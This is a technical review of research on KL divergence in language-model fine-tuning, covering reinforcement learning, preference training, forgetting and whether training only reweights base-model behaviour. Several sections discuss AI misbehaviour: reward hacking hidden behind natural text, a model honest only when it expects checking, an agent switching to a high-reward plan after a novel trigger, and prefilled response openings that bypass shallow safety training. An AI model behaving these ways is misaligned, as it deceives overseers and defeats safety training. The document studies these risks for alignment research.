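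Other training methods reach further down. *Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods with verifiable rewards on 30 problems that the base model usually failed. The paper's own method shows a copy of the model a correct solution, then computes the probability the copy assigns to each token of the original's answer. When that answer is right, training gives extra weight to tokens to which the copy assigns a lower probability than the original did. This is meant to reinforce ways of reaching the answer that the model found for itself.

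At positions with a large shift, GRPO and a method that follows the informed copy kept about 80% of the base model's leading candidates. The reversed method kept about half of the top 20. It also turned tokens with a base probability below one in 1,000 into first choices more than ten times as often as the other two methods. Raising such a token to 50% requires a divergence of at least 2.8 nats, more than twice the minimum for the change in Qwen3-14B's opening. The reversed method scored 22.5% on AIME 2024 with Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with 15.0% for GRPO. How far training reaches into the base model's unlikely tokens therefore depends partly on the algorithm, and findings about GRPO don't set a limit for reinforcement learning in general.

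### Chat models trained on preferences

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 questions, always choosing its most likely token, and checked where the base model ranked each token. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% among its top three. Tokens outside the top three often reflected style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". The KL divergence between the two models fell as the response went on.

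These percentages understate the change. A token whose probability rises from 30% to 95% counts as unshifted if it was already the base model's first choice, but it can contribute about 1 nat to the divergence. The comparison is also with the base model, so it includes the effects of supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training. Two other chat models that had only supervised fine-tuning showed similarly few shifted tokens, which suggests the pattern doesn't require preference training.

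In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) isolated the preference-training step by comparing a DPO-trained Llama 3 model with its own supervised reference on 1,000 instructions. The divergence was again high in the first tokens and fell considerably later on. They also had the DPO model generate the beginning of each response and the reference generate the rest. For the same divergence from the reference, measured in nats, this produced higher reward than applying a weaker or stronger version of the DPO change at every token. The reward scores came from a reward model, not from people.

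However, the useful information in preference data extends well beyond the first few words. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on shortened responses and measured how often GPT-4o preferred its answers to a standard model's, with a correction for length. Training on the first half of each response gave a rate of 25.2%, about the same as the 24.9% from full responses. Training on the first quarter gave 21.1%, no better than the 21.5% before training.

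*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for why supervised fine-tuning and DPO may concentrate their changes at the start of a response when they teach refusal. Once a response begins as a refusal, the base model already tends to continue it as one. Training therefore has little to correct at later positions, which produce only small updates.

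Later work showed that the changes after a response's opening are also significant. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also found the largest differences between base and chat models in roughly the first ten tokens. Adding a linear layer to the base model removed nearly all of the difference in those tokens, but much less of it in later ones. The same layer recovered 58% of the improvement on school mathematics and 78% on a test of truthfulness, so the rest depended on more complex changes.

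A change confined to the opening is a weakness if safety depends on it. Wang and colleagues gave the Olmo base model unsafe requests and supplied the first words of its response. The model produced harmful content 42.4% of the time when the response began with "Okay" and a comma, but only 0.2% of the time when it began with the full stop, blank line and "Okay" that had helped with mathematics. Training can also spread its changes over a whole response. *SAVeR$^2$* used verifiable rewards to train for safety throughout the model's reasoning and final answer. Divergence from the base model stayed high well past the opening on safety prompts, but remained very low on general prompts.

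## Does a larger divergence erase abilities the model already had?

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A larger KL divergence from the starting model often goes with more forgetting, but it doesn't reliably predict how much the model forgets. In one run, scores on unrelated benchmarks fell 14 points at a divergence of 3 nats, while in another they didn't fall at 71 nats.

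### Forgetting plotted against divergence

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on solving mathematics problems, answering chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. In mathematics and chemistry, the supervised models learned from correct answers written by DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and coding.

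As accuracy on the new task rose, the models trained by reinforcement learning did nearly as well as before on earlier tasks, while the supervised models got worse at them. The difference was largest in mathematics, where the supervised models lost much of their other ability even when they improved only slightly on the new task. In chemistry, supervised models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all faced the same trade-off.

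Finding out what predicts forgetting required many runs trained to convergence, which takes too much compute with language models. The researchers therefore used a small network that classifies images of handwritten digits and of clothes. They fine-tuned it on the digits and counted any label of the right parity as correct, so an image of a 4 could be labelled 0 or 8. Many different networks could therefore be fully accurate on the digits. The researchers measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on clothes.

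On the digit images, forgetting followed the same curve against KL divergence for both training methods. A quadratic in the KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. For the language models, a quadratic in the KL explained 71%.

These divergences are forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over the starting model's outputs. Preference-training runs usually report reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)$. In the image experiment, reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.93, but the two can differ greatly in size. For best-of-64, reverse KL is 3.2 nats and forward KL is 59. A forward-KL curve therefore can't be used to estimate forgetting from a summarizer's 18 nats of reverse KL.

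To test whether the divergence itself mattered, Shenfeld and colleagues built a supervised dataset with the smallest KL possible when every label is correct. It keeps the starting network's proportions among the correct labels for each image. If the network gives each of the five even labels 18% for an image of a 4, and the odd labels 10% in total, the dataset gives each even label 20%. One of the ordinary supervised datasets instead labelled every even digit 0. Supervised training on the constructed dataset caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

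### Runs that depart from the curve

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Retaining by Doing*, that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, but the link between forgetting and KL was weaker in their runs. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), then measured the average drop in score on the other tasks and on further mathematics and safety tests. They compared GRPO with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on the starting model's own correct answers and one on a larger model's. The table gives forward KL, estimated from 100 examples, and the average drop in percentage points for their two smallest models.

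| Training task | Method | Llama 1B: KL | Llama 1B: loss | Qwen 1.5B: KL | Qwen 1.5B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | GRPO | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| IFEval | Supervised, own answers | 52.4 | 6.9 | 25.0 | 3.0 |
| IFEval | Supervised, larger model's answers | 61.1 | 26.2 | 47.8 | 6.2 |
| MMLU | GRPO | 4.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | Supervised, own answers | 39.3 | 34.6 | 3.0 | 14.0 |
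| MMLU | Supervised, larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Countdown | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 | 34.9 | 0.9 |
| Countdown | Supervised, own answers | 796.7 | 25.3 | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Countdown | Supervised, larger model's answers | 1,254.7 | 24.2 | 846.6 | 29.5 |

The correlation between KL and loss over these 18 runs is 0.52, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.27, compared with 0.71 for Shenfeld and colleagues' language models. In four of the six comparisons between the two kinds of supervised training, the run with the larger KL lost less.

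Pooling the three training tasks accounts for much of the weakness in the correlation, because the Countdown runs have far higher KL values than the others for similar losses in ability. Within each task, the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for each of the other two, though with only six runs per task. The same KL value can evidently accompany different amounts of damage, depending on the prompts used to measure KL. Even within a task, most of the correlation comes from the gap between GRPO and supervised training, so KL does little to predict which of two supervised runs will forget more.

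The experimental designs also differ. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one starting language model under many different settings, which is more likely to produce a smooth curve than a few runs on two models. An estimate of forward KL from 100 examples may also be noisy, because a few responses that training made extremely unlikely can dominate the average.

Other studies are divided. In *GFT* (2026), which trained models on mathematics, supervised fine-tuning again had both the largest KL and the largest losses in ability, while GRPO stayed close to the starting model. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compared ways of fine-tuning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on new documents. The correlations between per-token KL and forgetting ranged from −0.55 to 0.54, but each came from only six runs. With so few runs, a correlation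 needs a magnitude above about 0.8 to be unlikely to have arisen by chance.

### Why reinforcement learning tends to stay close

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to training on responses the model currently produces. If the reward only marks responses as right or wrong, each step moves the model toward the distribution of its own correct responses, which is the nearest fully correct distribution in reverse KL. They prove that repeating such steps leads to the fully correct model nearest the starting point, provided that the models training can reach form an exponential family. Neural networks generally don't, so the theorem explains why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model but doesn't guarantee that it will. This tendency doesn't depend on a KL penalty, which may be why some runs without one stay close to their starting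 models.

In their chemistry experiment, a simplified algorithm that learned only from the model's correct responses behaved much like GRPO. An offline method that learned from right and wrong answers from other sources behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion by removing GRPO's KL penalty, which made little difference except when they trained Llama models on IFEval.

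One of Chen and colleagues' results seems to conflict with this explanation. Supervised training on the starting model's own correct answers caused heavy forgetting, even though those answers are samples from exactly the distribution that is best according to the theory. A likely reason is that a language model trained twice on a few sampled answers per prompt learns those particular answers and gives them more probability than they had in the original distribution. This would have been less of a risk for the image network, which had only ten labels to learn. Lowering the learning rate reduced the forgetting but also the gain on the new task. Generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data caused little or no forgetting, and the gains were similar to those from ordinary supervised training.

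How much a model forgets also depends on where its training answers come from. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), supervised training on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B than in Qwen3-14B, whose own responses were presumably more like Qwen3-32B's.

Simple models of forgetting help explain the pattern. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) represents an old and a new skill as two bell curves. Supervised training on new data alone reduces the old skill's share to zero, while an objective like reinforcement learning's disturbs the old skill only where the curves overlap. However, the second objective's target includes the old skill, which provides some of the protection. In similar simulations by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new skill was far from anything the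 model already did.

### Divergence on the old tasks

A KL value measured on the new task doesn't show how much the model has changed on old ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that uses the old task's prompts instead. For scores between 0 and 1, it becomes

$$\text{loss in average score}\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)},$$

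where the KL is per response. To guarantee a loss of at most 10 points, the KL must be no more than 0.02 nats. Above 2 nats, the bound guarantees nothing. Actual losses can be far smaller, since the bound allows for the possibility that every change in the responses is harmful.

The same team trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that takes images and text, on five tasks in turn. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and no KL penalty, its average score on the tasks fell from 59.3% just after learning each one to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With supervised training, the average fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. On separate benchmarks, the original model averaged 59.5%, the GRPO model 53.1% and the supervised model 44.9%. Reinforcement learning therefore caused less forgetting than supervised training but didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty on the current task's prompts raised this model's final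 GRPO average to 52.2%, but the penalty didn't help consistently across three model sizes.

Even KL on the old tasks can misrank models by how much they forget. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with supervised fine-tuning, then continued with reinforcement learning. On the retention benchmarks, the final model had a larger KL from the original than the supervised model did, yet it kept more of its earlier ability. KL counts every change in the output probabilities, including those that don't affect whether an answer is right. The final model also still used about 68% of the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that the original relied on for the science questions, compared with 52% for the supervised model. These results come from one small model and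 need repeating.

### Benchmark scores after preference training

The experiments above mostly trained models on tasks with checkable answers. The best-known early results on preference training itself come from Bai and colleagues, who trained assistants in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and tested them on seven benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense and story completion. Training for helpfulness and harmlessness lowered the small models' scores, a loss the researchers called an "alignment tax". The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved, except on trivia, when they answered without examples in the prompt, and did about as well as before when given examples.

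Coding followed the same pattern. Bai and colleagues took models already fine-tuned on Python and gave them the usual preference training, which contained almost no code. The small models got worse at writing functions, while the large ones improved slightly, although adding a suitable prompt to the original large model helped a little more. The comparison between sizes isn't entirely fair, because people had mostly judged responses from 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward models were trained on less of the kind of text that small models write.

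Losses can still appear in larger models. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, which has 7 billion parameters, to be safe and helpful. Its general knowledge score barely changed, from 55.0% to 54.9%, and its coding score rose from 28.7% to 32.3%, but its instruction-following score fell from 39.6% to 34.4%.

### How later fine-tuning erodes preference training

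Later fine-tuning can make a model lose what it learned in preference training. Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned their safety-trained models on school mathematics and measured safety and helpfulness as the models moved away from their preference-trained state. Both scores fell as the divergence grew, though less in larger models. At about 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness had nearly collapsed in every model. In a wider test of 48 fine-tuning settings on Mistral, most runs ended between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token.

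Some abilities eroded more than others. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the safety-trained Mistral improved on that task from 48.4% to 55.5%. Its general knowledge score dropped by less than a point, but its coding score fell from 32.3% to 24.4%. In another experiment, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test from 56.6% to 73.0%. Supervised training on 25,000 coding examples then lowered that score to 42.3%, well below its starting point.

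Sabbaghi and colleagues propose making models sturdier in advance by maximizing the lowest average reward that any model within $\rho$ nats could have. For small $\rho$, this is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(r)}.$$

The subtracted term has the same form as the square-root limit on reward gains. A given divergence can do less harm if the model's responses all earn similar rewards, so the method puts extra weight on avoiding low-scoring responses. With this method, the model scored 64.5% in mathematics after the same coding fine-tuning, with a similar gain in coding. To choose the method's strength, the researchers put per-token KL values into a formula derived for whole responses. The setting worked well in their tests, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that the formula suggests.

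*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* found that fine-tuning partly returns a model to its pretrained state. Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.2% on instruction following as a base model and 80.7% after post-training, then fell to 65.8% after fine-tuning on 5,000 synthetic news passages. Its mathematics score rose from 27.4% to 49.9%, then fell to 24.5%. Across seven benchmarks, the abilities that gained most from post-training tended to lose most during this fine-tuning, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.98 in four models. Fine-tuning can also restore some of an ability that post-training reduced. Qwen3-8B's score on a set of reasoning problems dropped from 56.5% to 47.4% during post-training and recovered to 53.9% after fine-tuning on the news passages. These models' post-training included supervised stages, so the results don't isolate what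 preference training added.

### Which divergences have left abilities intact?

Chen and colleagues' GRPO runs give the clearest measured range of divergence, with forward KL between 0.4 and 71 nats in two small models. Those models lost at most 1.6 points on average across tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and safety. The larger models, for which they report no KL, also kept their conversational ability. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against GPT-4 was 41.6% before training and 42.0% after GRPO on Countdown, whereas supervised training on the same task reduced it to zero.

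For preference training and the usual direction of KL, the evidence comes from Bai and colleagues' assistants, which stayed below roughly 100 nats. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters kept or improved their average scores on tests of knowledge, common sense and story completion, while the small models didn't. The early summarizers, at 14 to 18 nats, were well within this range, but they had at most 6.7 billion parameters, and training on a narrow task such as summarization may affect other abilities differently.

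No experiment has established a divergence that is safe for every training method. The 14-point loss at 3 nats came from supervised training on the model's own correct answers, while the same model lost half a point at 0.4 nats when trained with GRPO on the same task.

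## Does a small divergence show that training only selects among existing behaviours?

If a trained model reliably does something and its KL divergence is small, the reference model must already have done the same thing some of the time. One argument about AI safety goes much further than this:

1. Preference training moves a model by at most a few dozen nats per response.
2. A change that small can only reweight what the base model already does.
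3. Abilities and dispositions from pretraining therefore survive.
4. Alignment training that comes this late can't bind them.

Different sources support each step of the argument. For the first, Bai and colleagues put the divergence of their assistants below 100 nats, and a commenter on the forum post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* describes current practice as "only optimizing the policy a small amount". For the second, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) concludes from mathematics experiments that training "primarily increases the probability of successful trajectories already present in the base distribution". For the third, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that if the starting model sometimes produces bad outputs, the optimal model under a KL penalty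 does too.

The fourth step has less evidence behind it. Tomasz Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, comes closest to supporting it. He found that using human feedback from the start of pretraining tends to work better than using it only in supervised fine-tuning. The most effective method was a simple one, which labels the pretraining text with scores for how well it fits human preferences and trains the model to imitate text given its score. This is a reason to use feedback early, but it doesn't show that feedback used only in fine-tuning fails.

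The first step is also weaker than it looks, because the exact figures come mostly from summarization and question-answering models trained before 2022 and don't include the distance between the base model and the supervised one.

### Does a straight line indicate selection?

Bai and colleagues asked whether RLHF teaches new skills or is "simply focusing the model on generating a sub-distribution of existing behaviors". They called the question subtle and perhaps ill-defined, and suggested making it precise by counting training as selection for as long as the reward grows in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. They had noticed a similar relation in Stiennon and colleagues' results from keeping the top k of N samples, a method that only selects among existing outputs. If the conjecture were right, developers could treat a departure from this relation as a warning that a new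 kind of behaviour was emerging.

However, their own explanation of the straight line, described earlier, relies on the change to the model being small. It applies equally well whether training teaches the model a new behaviour or makes an existing one more frequent.

Pure selection can also produce a bend. Suppose the reference answers a question correctly 1% of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. Reweighting its answers until 10% are correct raises the average reward by 0.09 at a divergence of 0.14 nats, a gain of 0.24 per unit of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. Reweighting until all are correct raises it by 0.99 at 4.6 nats, a gain of 0.46 per unit. The gain per unit nearly doubles, although the model produces no answer that the reference couldn't. Gao and colleagues found something similar with best-of-n. A straight line fitted the proxy scores poorly, even though the curve looked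 fairly straight and seemed to approach a line at larger divergences.

### Training as Bayesian updating

A second defence of the selection view is that the reference model acts as a prior that the reward updates, as the first section described. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that the penalty is therefore more than a technical fix, because without it the best possible model gives only the highest-scoring response, however good the reward is.

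In an example from the forum version of their paper, researchers trained a model without the penalty and rewarded any text containing the word "Paris", with no bonus for repeating it. The model ended up mentioning Paris as often as possible, and its texts had very little variety. Updating on "this text mentions Paris" would have produced the ordinary variety of texts about Paris.

A network may be unable to represent the updated distribution exactly. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, proved that the penalized objective then favours the model with the smallest divergence from that distribution, among those the network can represent. The Bayesian view thus describes the target of training, but a finite run may not reach it, and the view doesn't apply to the many recent recipes without a penalty.

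*Agentic Monte Carlo* extends the result to agents that act over many steps by treating everything that happens in a task as one long response. This is exact if the environment is deterministic. If the environment is partly random, updating on a high reward would also make lucky events more likely, which an agent can't do by changing its behaviour.

The view proposed by Korbak and his co-authors explains the square-root relation when scores are normally distributed, although they list it among the findings their view didn't yet explain. In that case, the update raises the mean score by exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, as shown in an earlier section.

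A divergence of 18 nats is still a large update. It corresponds to an average factor of 66 million, and evidence of that strength could single out one person from the population of France. Whether a bad disposition survives such an update in practice depends on the reward and on β. Suppose the reference model behaves badly in 1% of responses and the reward model scores those responses one point lower than the rest. The optimal model then behaves badly in 0.37% of responses if β is 1, and in about one in 2.2 million if β is 0.1.

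*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs* correctly states that the probability of an undesirable output never reaches zero, and that pushing it below the optimum must lower the penalized reward. But a behaviour with a probability of one in 2.2 million is a poor example of a disposition that training failed to control. Bad behaviour that the reward model scores highly is a more serious problem, because the same update makes it more common.

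### How much safety does closeness provide?

Commenters on the forum version disagreed about whether staying near the original model is valuable in itself. One called it "more of a hack" and preferred to write down what developers want and optimize that. This commenter saw the penalty mainly as a way to keep the model exploring and to slow its changes enough for the reward model to keep up. Another doubted that people will ever give good feedback on something as complex as whether a model is telling the truth. If they can't, staying close to existing text limits how far training can exploit their mistakes.

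*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which considers using language models as predictors conditioned on observations, also describes the Bayesian reading as useful. It notes that developers often want a modest update rather than a model that maximizes the reward without limit.

The post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* considers whether limits on divergence explain why language models seem less prone to bizarre solutions than the game-playing programs of the 2010s. In its example, a machine is asked to get a grandmother out of a burning building. The author argues that a model trained to lead her out through the front door is unlikely to blow up the building, even if it predicts a high reward for doing so, unless something similar has succeeded before.

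One commenter on the post accepts that a KL penalty keeps text natural, but adds, "I don't think it puts much regularization on the long-term plans". The commenter expects that a penalized model could still write long, beautiful paragraphs that lead up to blatant reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how reward is assigned).

The arithmetic supports this reply. If the reference cheats on one coding task in 1,000, a model can cheat on every task at a divergence of 6.9 nats. The divergence can stay at 6.9 nats whether the plan takes 50 tokens or 5,000, because the reference might readily write every sentence of it once it had begun to cheat. A divergence penalty discourages unusual text, but a harmful plan needn't contain any.

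Cohen and colleagues add that a model close to its base may still be far from the people whose writing the base learned to imitate. Suppose those people never give a certain harmful instruction, but the base model gives it one time in 1,000 because its training data couldn't rule it out. The base is still an excellent imitation, since the people's divergence from it is only 0.001 nats. But a trained model identical to the base has zero divergence from the base and infinite divergence from the people.

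Their theorem about an idealized predictor, mentioned earlier, allows much worse behaviour. An agent can behave like the predictor until a simple event occurs that has never occurred before, then switch to a plan with nearly the highest possible reward. The simpler the event, the less divergence this requires. More human data helps only by making the simplest event that has not yet occurred harder to describe, and this happens extremely slowly.

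Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible account of the human data assigns it, and requests help when the probabilities don't add up to one. If one of those accounts is correct, limiting the divergence from this imitator also limits the divergence from the people being imitated. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build it.

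### What a small number can hide

The second step of the argument, that a small change can only reweight existing behaviour, is trivially true. A language model assigns every string a nonzero probability, so every other model is a reweighting of it, including one with skills that the first model entirely lacks.

Suppose a base model can't multiply. Asked for the product of two three-digit numbers, it picks one of a million numbers at random. Now consider two ways of training it:

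- One model learns to answer 123,456 to every question.
- The other learns to multiply, and always gives the correct product.

Both models have moved 13.8 nats, slightly less than the larger of Stiennon and colleagues' final summarizers. The first has learned a trivial habit, while the second has learned which of a million answers belongs to each of 810,000 questions. KL divergence is an average per response, so it doesn't measure how much a model must have learned to choose the right response for each prompt.

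Even if the base model already gave the right product once in a million tries, as a defender of the selection view could reply, picking out that answer requires knowing how to multiply. In best-of-n, the reward model or checking program supplies that knowledge every time, but the trained model has to produce the right product without either one.

Reinforcement learning alone would rarely come across answers this uncommon, as an earlier section explained. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, cites a proof that a common family of these algorithms can't make progress if the base model never answers correctly. This proof supports the selection view better than a small divergence does, because it concerns which answers the algorithm can find, but it doesn't apply to supervised training.

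Another reason to distrust a small total is that "extremely small but well targeted perturbations" can change behaviour substantially, as Gao and colleagues point out. The average can also hide a large change on a few prompts, as an earlier section showed, and it excludes any change on prompts that weren't measured.

The divergence also doesn't depend on why a model responds as it does. One model might answer honestly in all circumstances, and another only when it expects someone to check. If the divergence between them is measured only on prompts where the second model expects a check, it can be zero. This equally weakens the third step and any claim that training has succeeded, because a small divergence can't show whether training replaced an old goal or left it in place.

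The total divergence after successive rounds of training can also be much larger than the sum of each round's divergence. For example, raising a behaviour's probability from one in a billion to 1% can take only 0.15 nats, and raising it from 1% to 90% can take only 3.8, but the final model is 18.3 nats from where it started.

### Does the argument prove too much?

If a divergence of a few dozen nats can't add new behaviours, that must be true of mathematics training as well as preference training. Some improvements in mathematics need very little divergence. As described earlier, a two-token opening nearly doubled one base model's accuracy at a divergence of two or three nats. In principle, the improvement that Zhang and colleagues measured on AIME problems, from 10.0% to 19.3%, could take as little as 0.04 nats. Real training runs can move a model much further, and the model trained with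 DAPO probably moved by more than 100 nats. We therefore can't tell from the number of nats whether training added abilities or adjusted the model's manner of responding.

Defenders of the argument can accept this, because some researchers think reinforcement learning adds no abilities in mathematics either. But their case then depends on direct evidence about abilities rather than on the size of the divergence.

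Comparing preference training with pretraining raises a similar difficulty. A model that guesses uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats per token. If pretraining reduces this to about 3 nats, an illustrative figure, the gain is 7.8 nats per token, or about 300 nats on a 40-token text. The final summarizers' 14 and 18 nats are each about a twentieth of that, which makes preference training look like a minor adjustment.

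The two quantities are different, though. Writing $D$ for the distribution of human text, $b$ for the base model and $u$ for uniform guessing, the gain from pretraining is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\left[\log\frac{b(y)}{u(y)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,u)-\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,b).$$

This is an average over text that people wrote, whereas the divergence in preference training is an average over the trained model's own responses. If the model matched human text perfectly, the gain would equal the base model's divergence from uniform guessing, but the starting point would still be random tokens rather than a working language model. Much of the 300 nats comes from spelling, grammar and staying on topic, which honest and dishonest answers share.

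Pretraining builds a model's abilities through many small reductions in loss, and the comparison would also make these look unimportant. Lowering the loss from 3.1 to 3.0 nats per token, for example, gains 4 nats on the same text, less than a third of either summarizer's divergence.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Most of the direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Researchers usually give the base model and the trained model $k$ tries at each problem and count the problems each solves at least once, a measure called pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, its chance of solving it within $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$. If training only selects among existing behaviours, the base model should catch up as $k$ grows.

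Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues, and it has been central to the debate since. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* gives a small example. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and took 29 school mathematics problems that the trained model got right but the base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely token. When sampled, the base model solved these problems 23.5% of the time on the first try, and it solved all 29 within 64 tries. Making success certain on such problems takes an average divergence from the base model of at least 1.4 nats. But these problems were fairly easy, so the result leaves open what happens on problems the base model almost never solves.

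In the same work, the researchers found that short training mostly taught the model to format its answers as required. When they restarted a run that seemed to have levelled off and trained for another 2,000 steps, accuracy apart from formatting rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They consider this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. A study that stops at the first plateau could miss this gain.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that training can create new abilities. They define an ability by whether a model can solve a problem in a realistic number of tries. Suppose a problem has five steps, and the base model gets each right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^5$, or 0.24%. If training raises each step to 70%, the model solves the problem 17% of the time. The model can now solve the problem in a realistic number of tries,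 though training only improved steps it could already sometimes do.

One study trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on four artificial algebraic systems, designed so that memorized answers from pretraining wouldn't help. The models were trained on 3,200 one-operation problems per system, then tested on 800 problems with two to five operations. Accuracy on the longer problems closely followed the product of the accuracies on their steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Training also made the models worse at some problems, because it maximizes the average reward, which can rise even when a few problems get worse if many others improve.

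That trade-off may explain why base models catch up. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training makes it always solve one and never solve the other. On the first try, the trained model solves 50% of the problems on average, and the base model solves 10%. After 64 tries at each problem, the trained model has still solved only one, while the base model has almost always solved both.

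The two sides disagree more about what counts as a "new" ability than about the facts. Wang, Li and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if the model's success rate on it is below about 2.3%, the highest rate compatible with 128 failures in a row. But a model with a success rate of 0.24% solves the five-step problem about once in 410 tries, and has a 27% chance of solving it within 128. Improving all five steps takes a divergence of only 1.7 nats. The trained model has a new ability for a user who can make only ten attempts, but not for someone asking what the base model could produce with enough sampling.

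Zhang and colleagues tested a stricter version of the selection view, in which training only makes the base model's likely responses more likely. They used power sampling, which needs no training and draws responses approximately in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.4 to 3.5 points in three base models, but the trained models were still about 10 points ahead. Power sampling gave no consistent gain on the harder AIME problems. Some of that failure came from the sampler, since the share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. The test also doesn't rule out the broader selection view, because training could make correct answers more common even when they weren't the most likely ones.

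Their other results suggest that training discards some useful variety. They generated text with the base model but used the trained model's top choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed. With 256 tries per problem, this combination solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. The combination used more computation per try because it ran both models at every token.

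*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked a model's internal features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can sometimes interpret, and scored how closely each was tied to reasoning. Thirteen features scored near zero at the first few checkpoints and clearly above zero by the end. The paper concludes that training built these reasoning behaviours from scratch, but a feature could also score near zero if it already existed and the model had not yet used it for reasoning.

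*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* offers a compromise in which training mostly improves selection where the base model already succeeds, but may unlock new behaviour near the limit of what the model can do. This fits both the 29 easy problems and the five-step chains. It also means that an experiment's result depends heavily on which problems the researchers choose.

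### Experiments that could separate selection from learning

Sampling the base model more often can't settle the question when the divergence is small, because the mathematics already guarantees that it will succeed eventually. If the trained model solves a problem with probability $q$ and its divergence on that problem is $K$ nats, the base model's chance $p$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{1}{p}\;\le\;\frac{K+h(q)}{q},\qquad h(q)=-q\log q-(1-q)\log(1-q).$$

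If the trained model solves a problem 90% of the time ($q$) and its divergence from the base model ($K$) is 5 nats, the base model must solve that problem at least once in about 370 tries on average. If $K$ is 100 nats, the guaranteed rate is too low to be useful, and only then can repeated sampling from the base model reveal anything surprising.

A better test compares the base model with chance. In the multiplication example, the base model eventually finds the right product, but no more often than random guessing would. If a trained model then gives correct products for pairs of numbers it never saw in training, it has learned something. If the base model had been right 5% of the time, it would already have had much of the skill. The test requires problems with long answers, so that lucky guesses are rare enough to ignore.

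A fixed cue, such as the same opening word on every problem, contains no information about any particular problem, so any accuracy it recovers must come from abilities the base model already had. By this standard, at least 35% of the gain in Zhang and colleagues' experiment was selection. It is unclear whether the rest was too, because the tokens that recovered most of it came from the trained model and varied with the problem. A search over many fixed cues and prompts could raise the 35% lower bound.

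Researchers could extend the design used by Wang, Li and colleagues by giving the base model its best prompt and many more tries, and by testing longer chains. With ten steps and a 30% chance of success at each step, the base model would succeed about once in 170,000 attempts, so sampling would no longer be a practical substitute for training.

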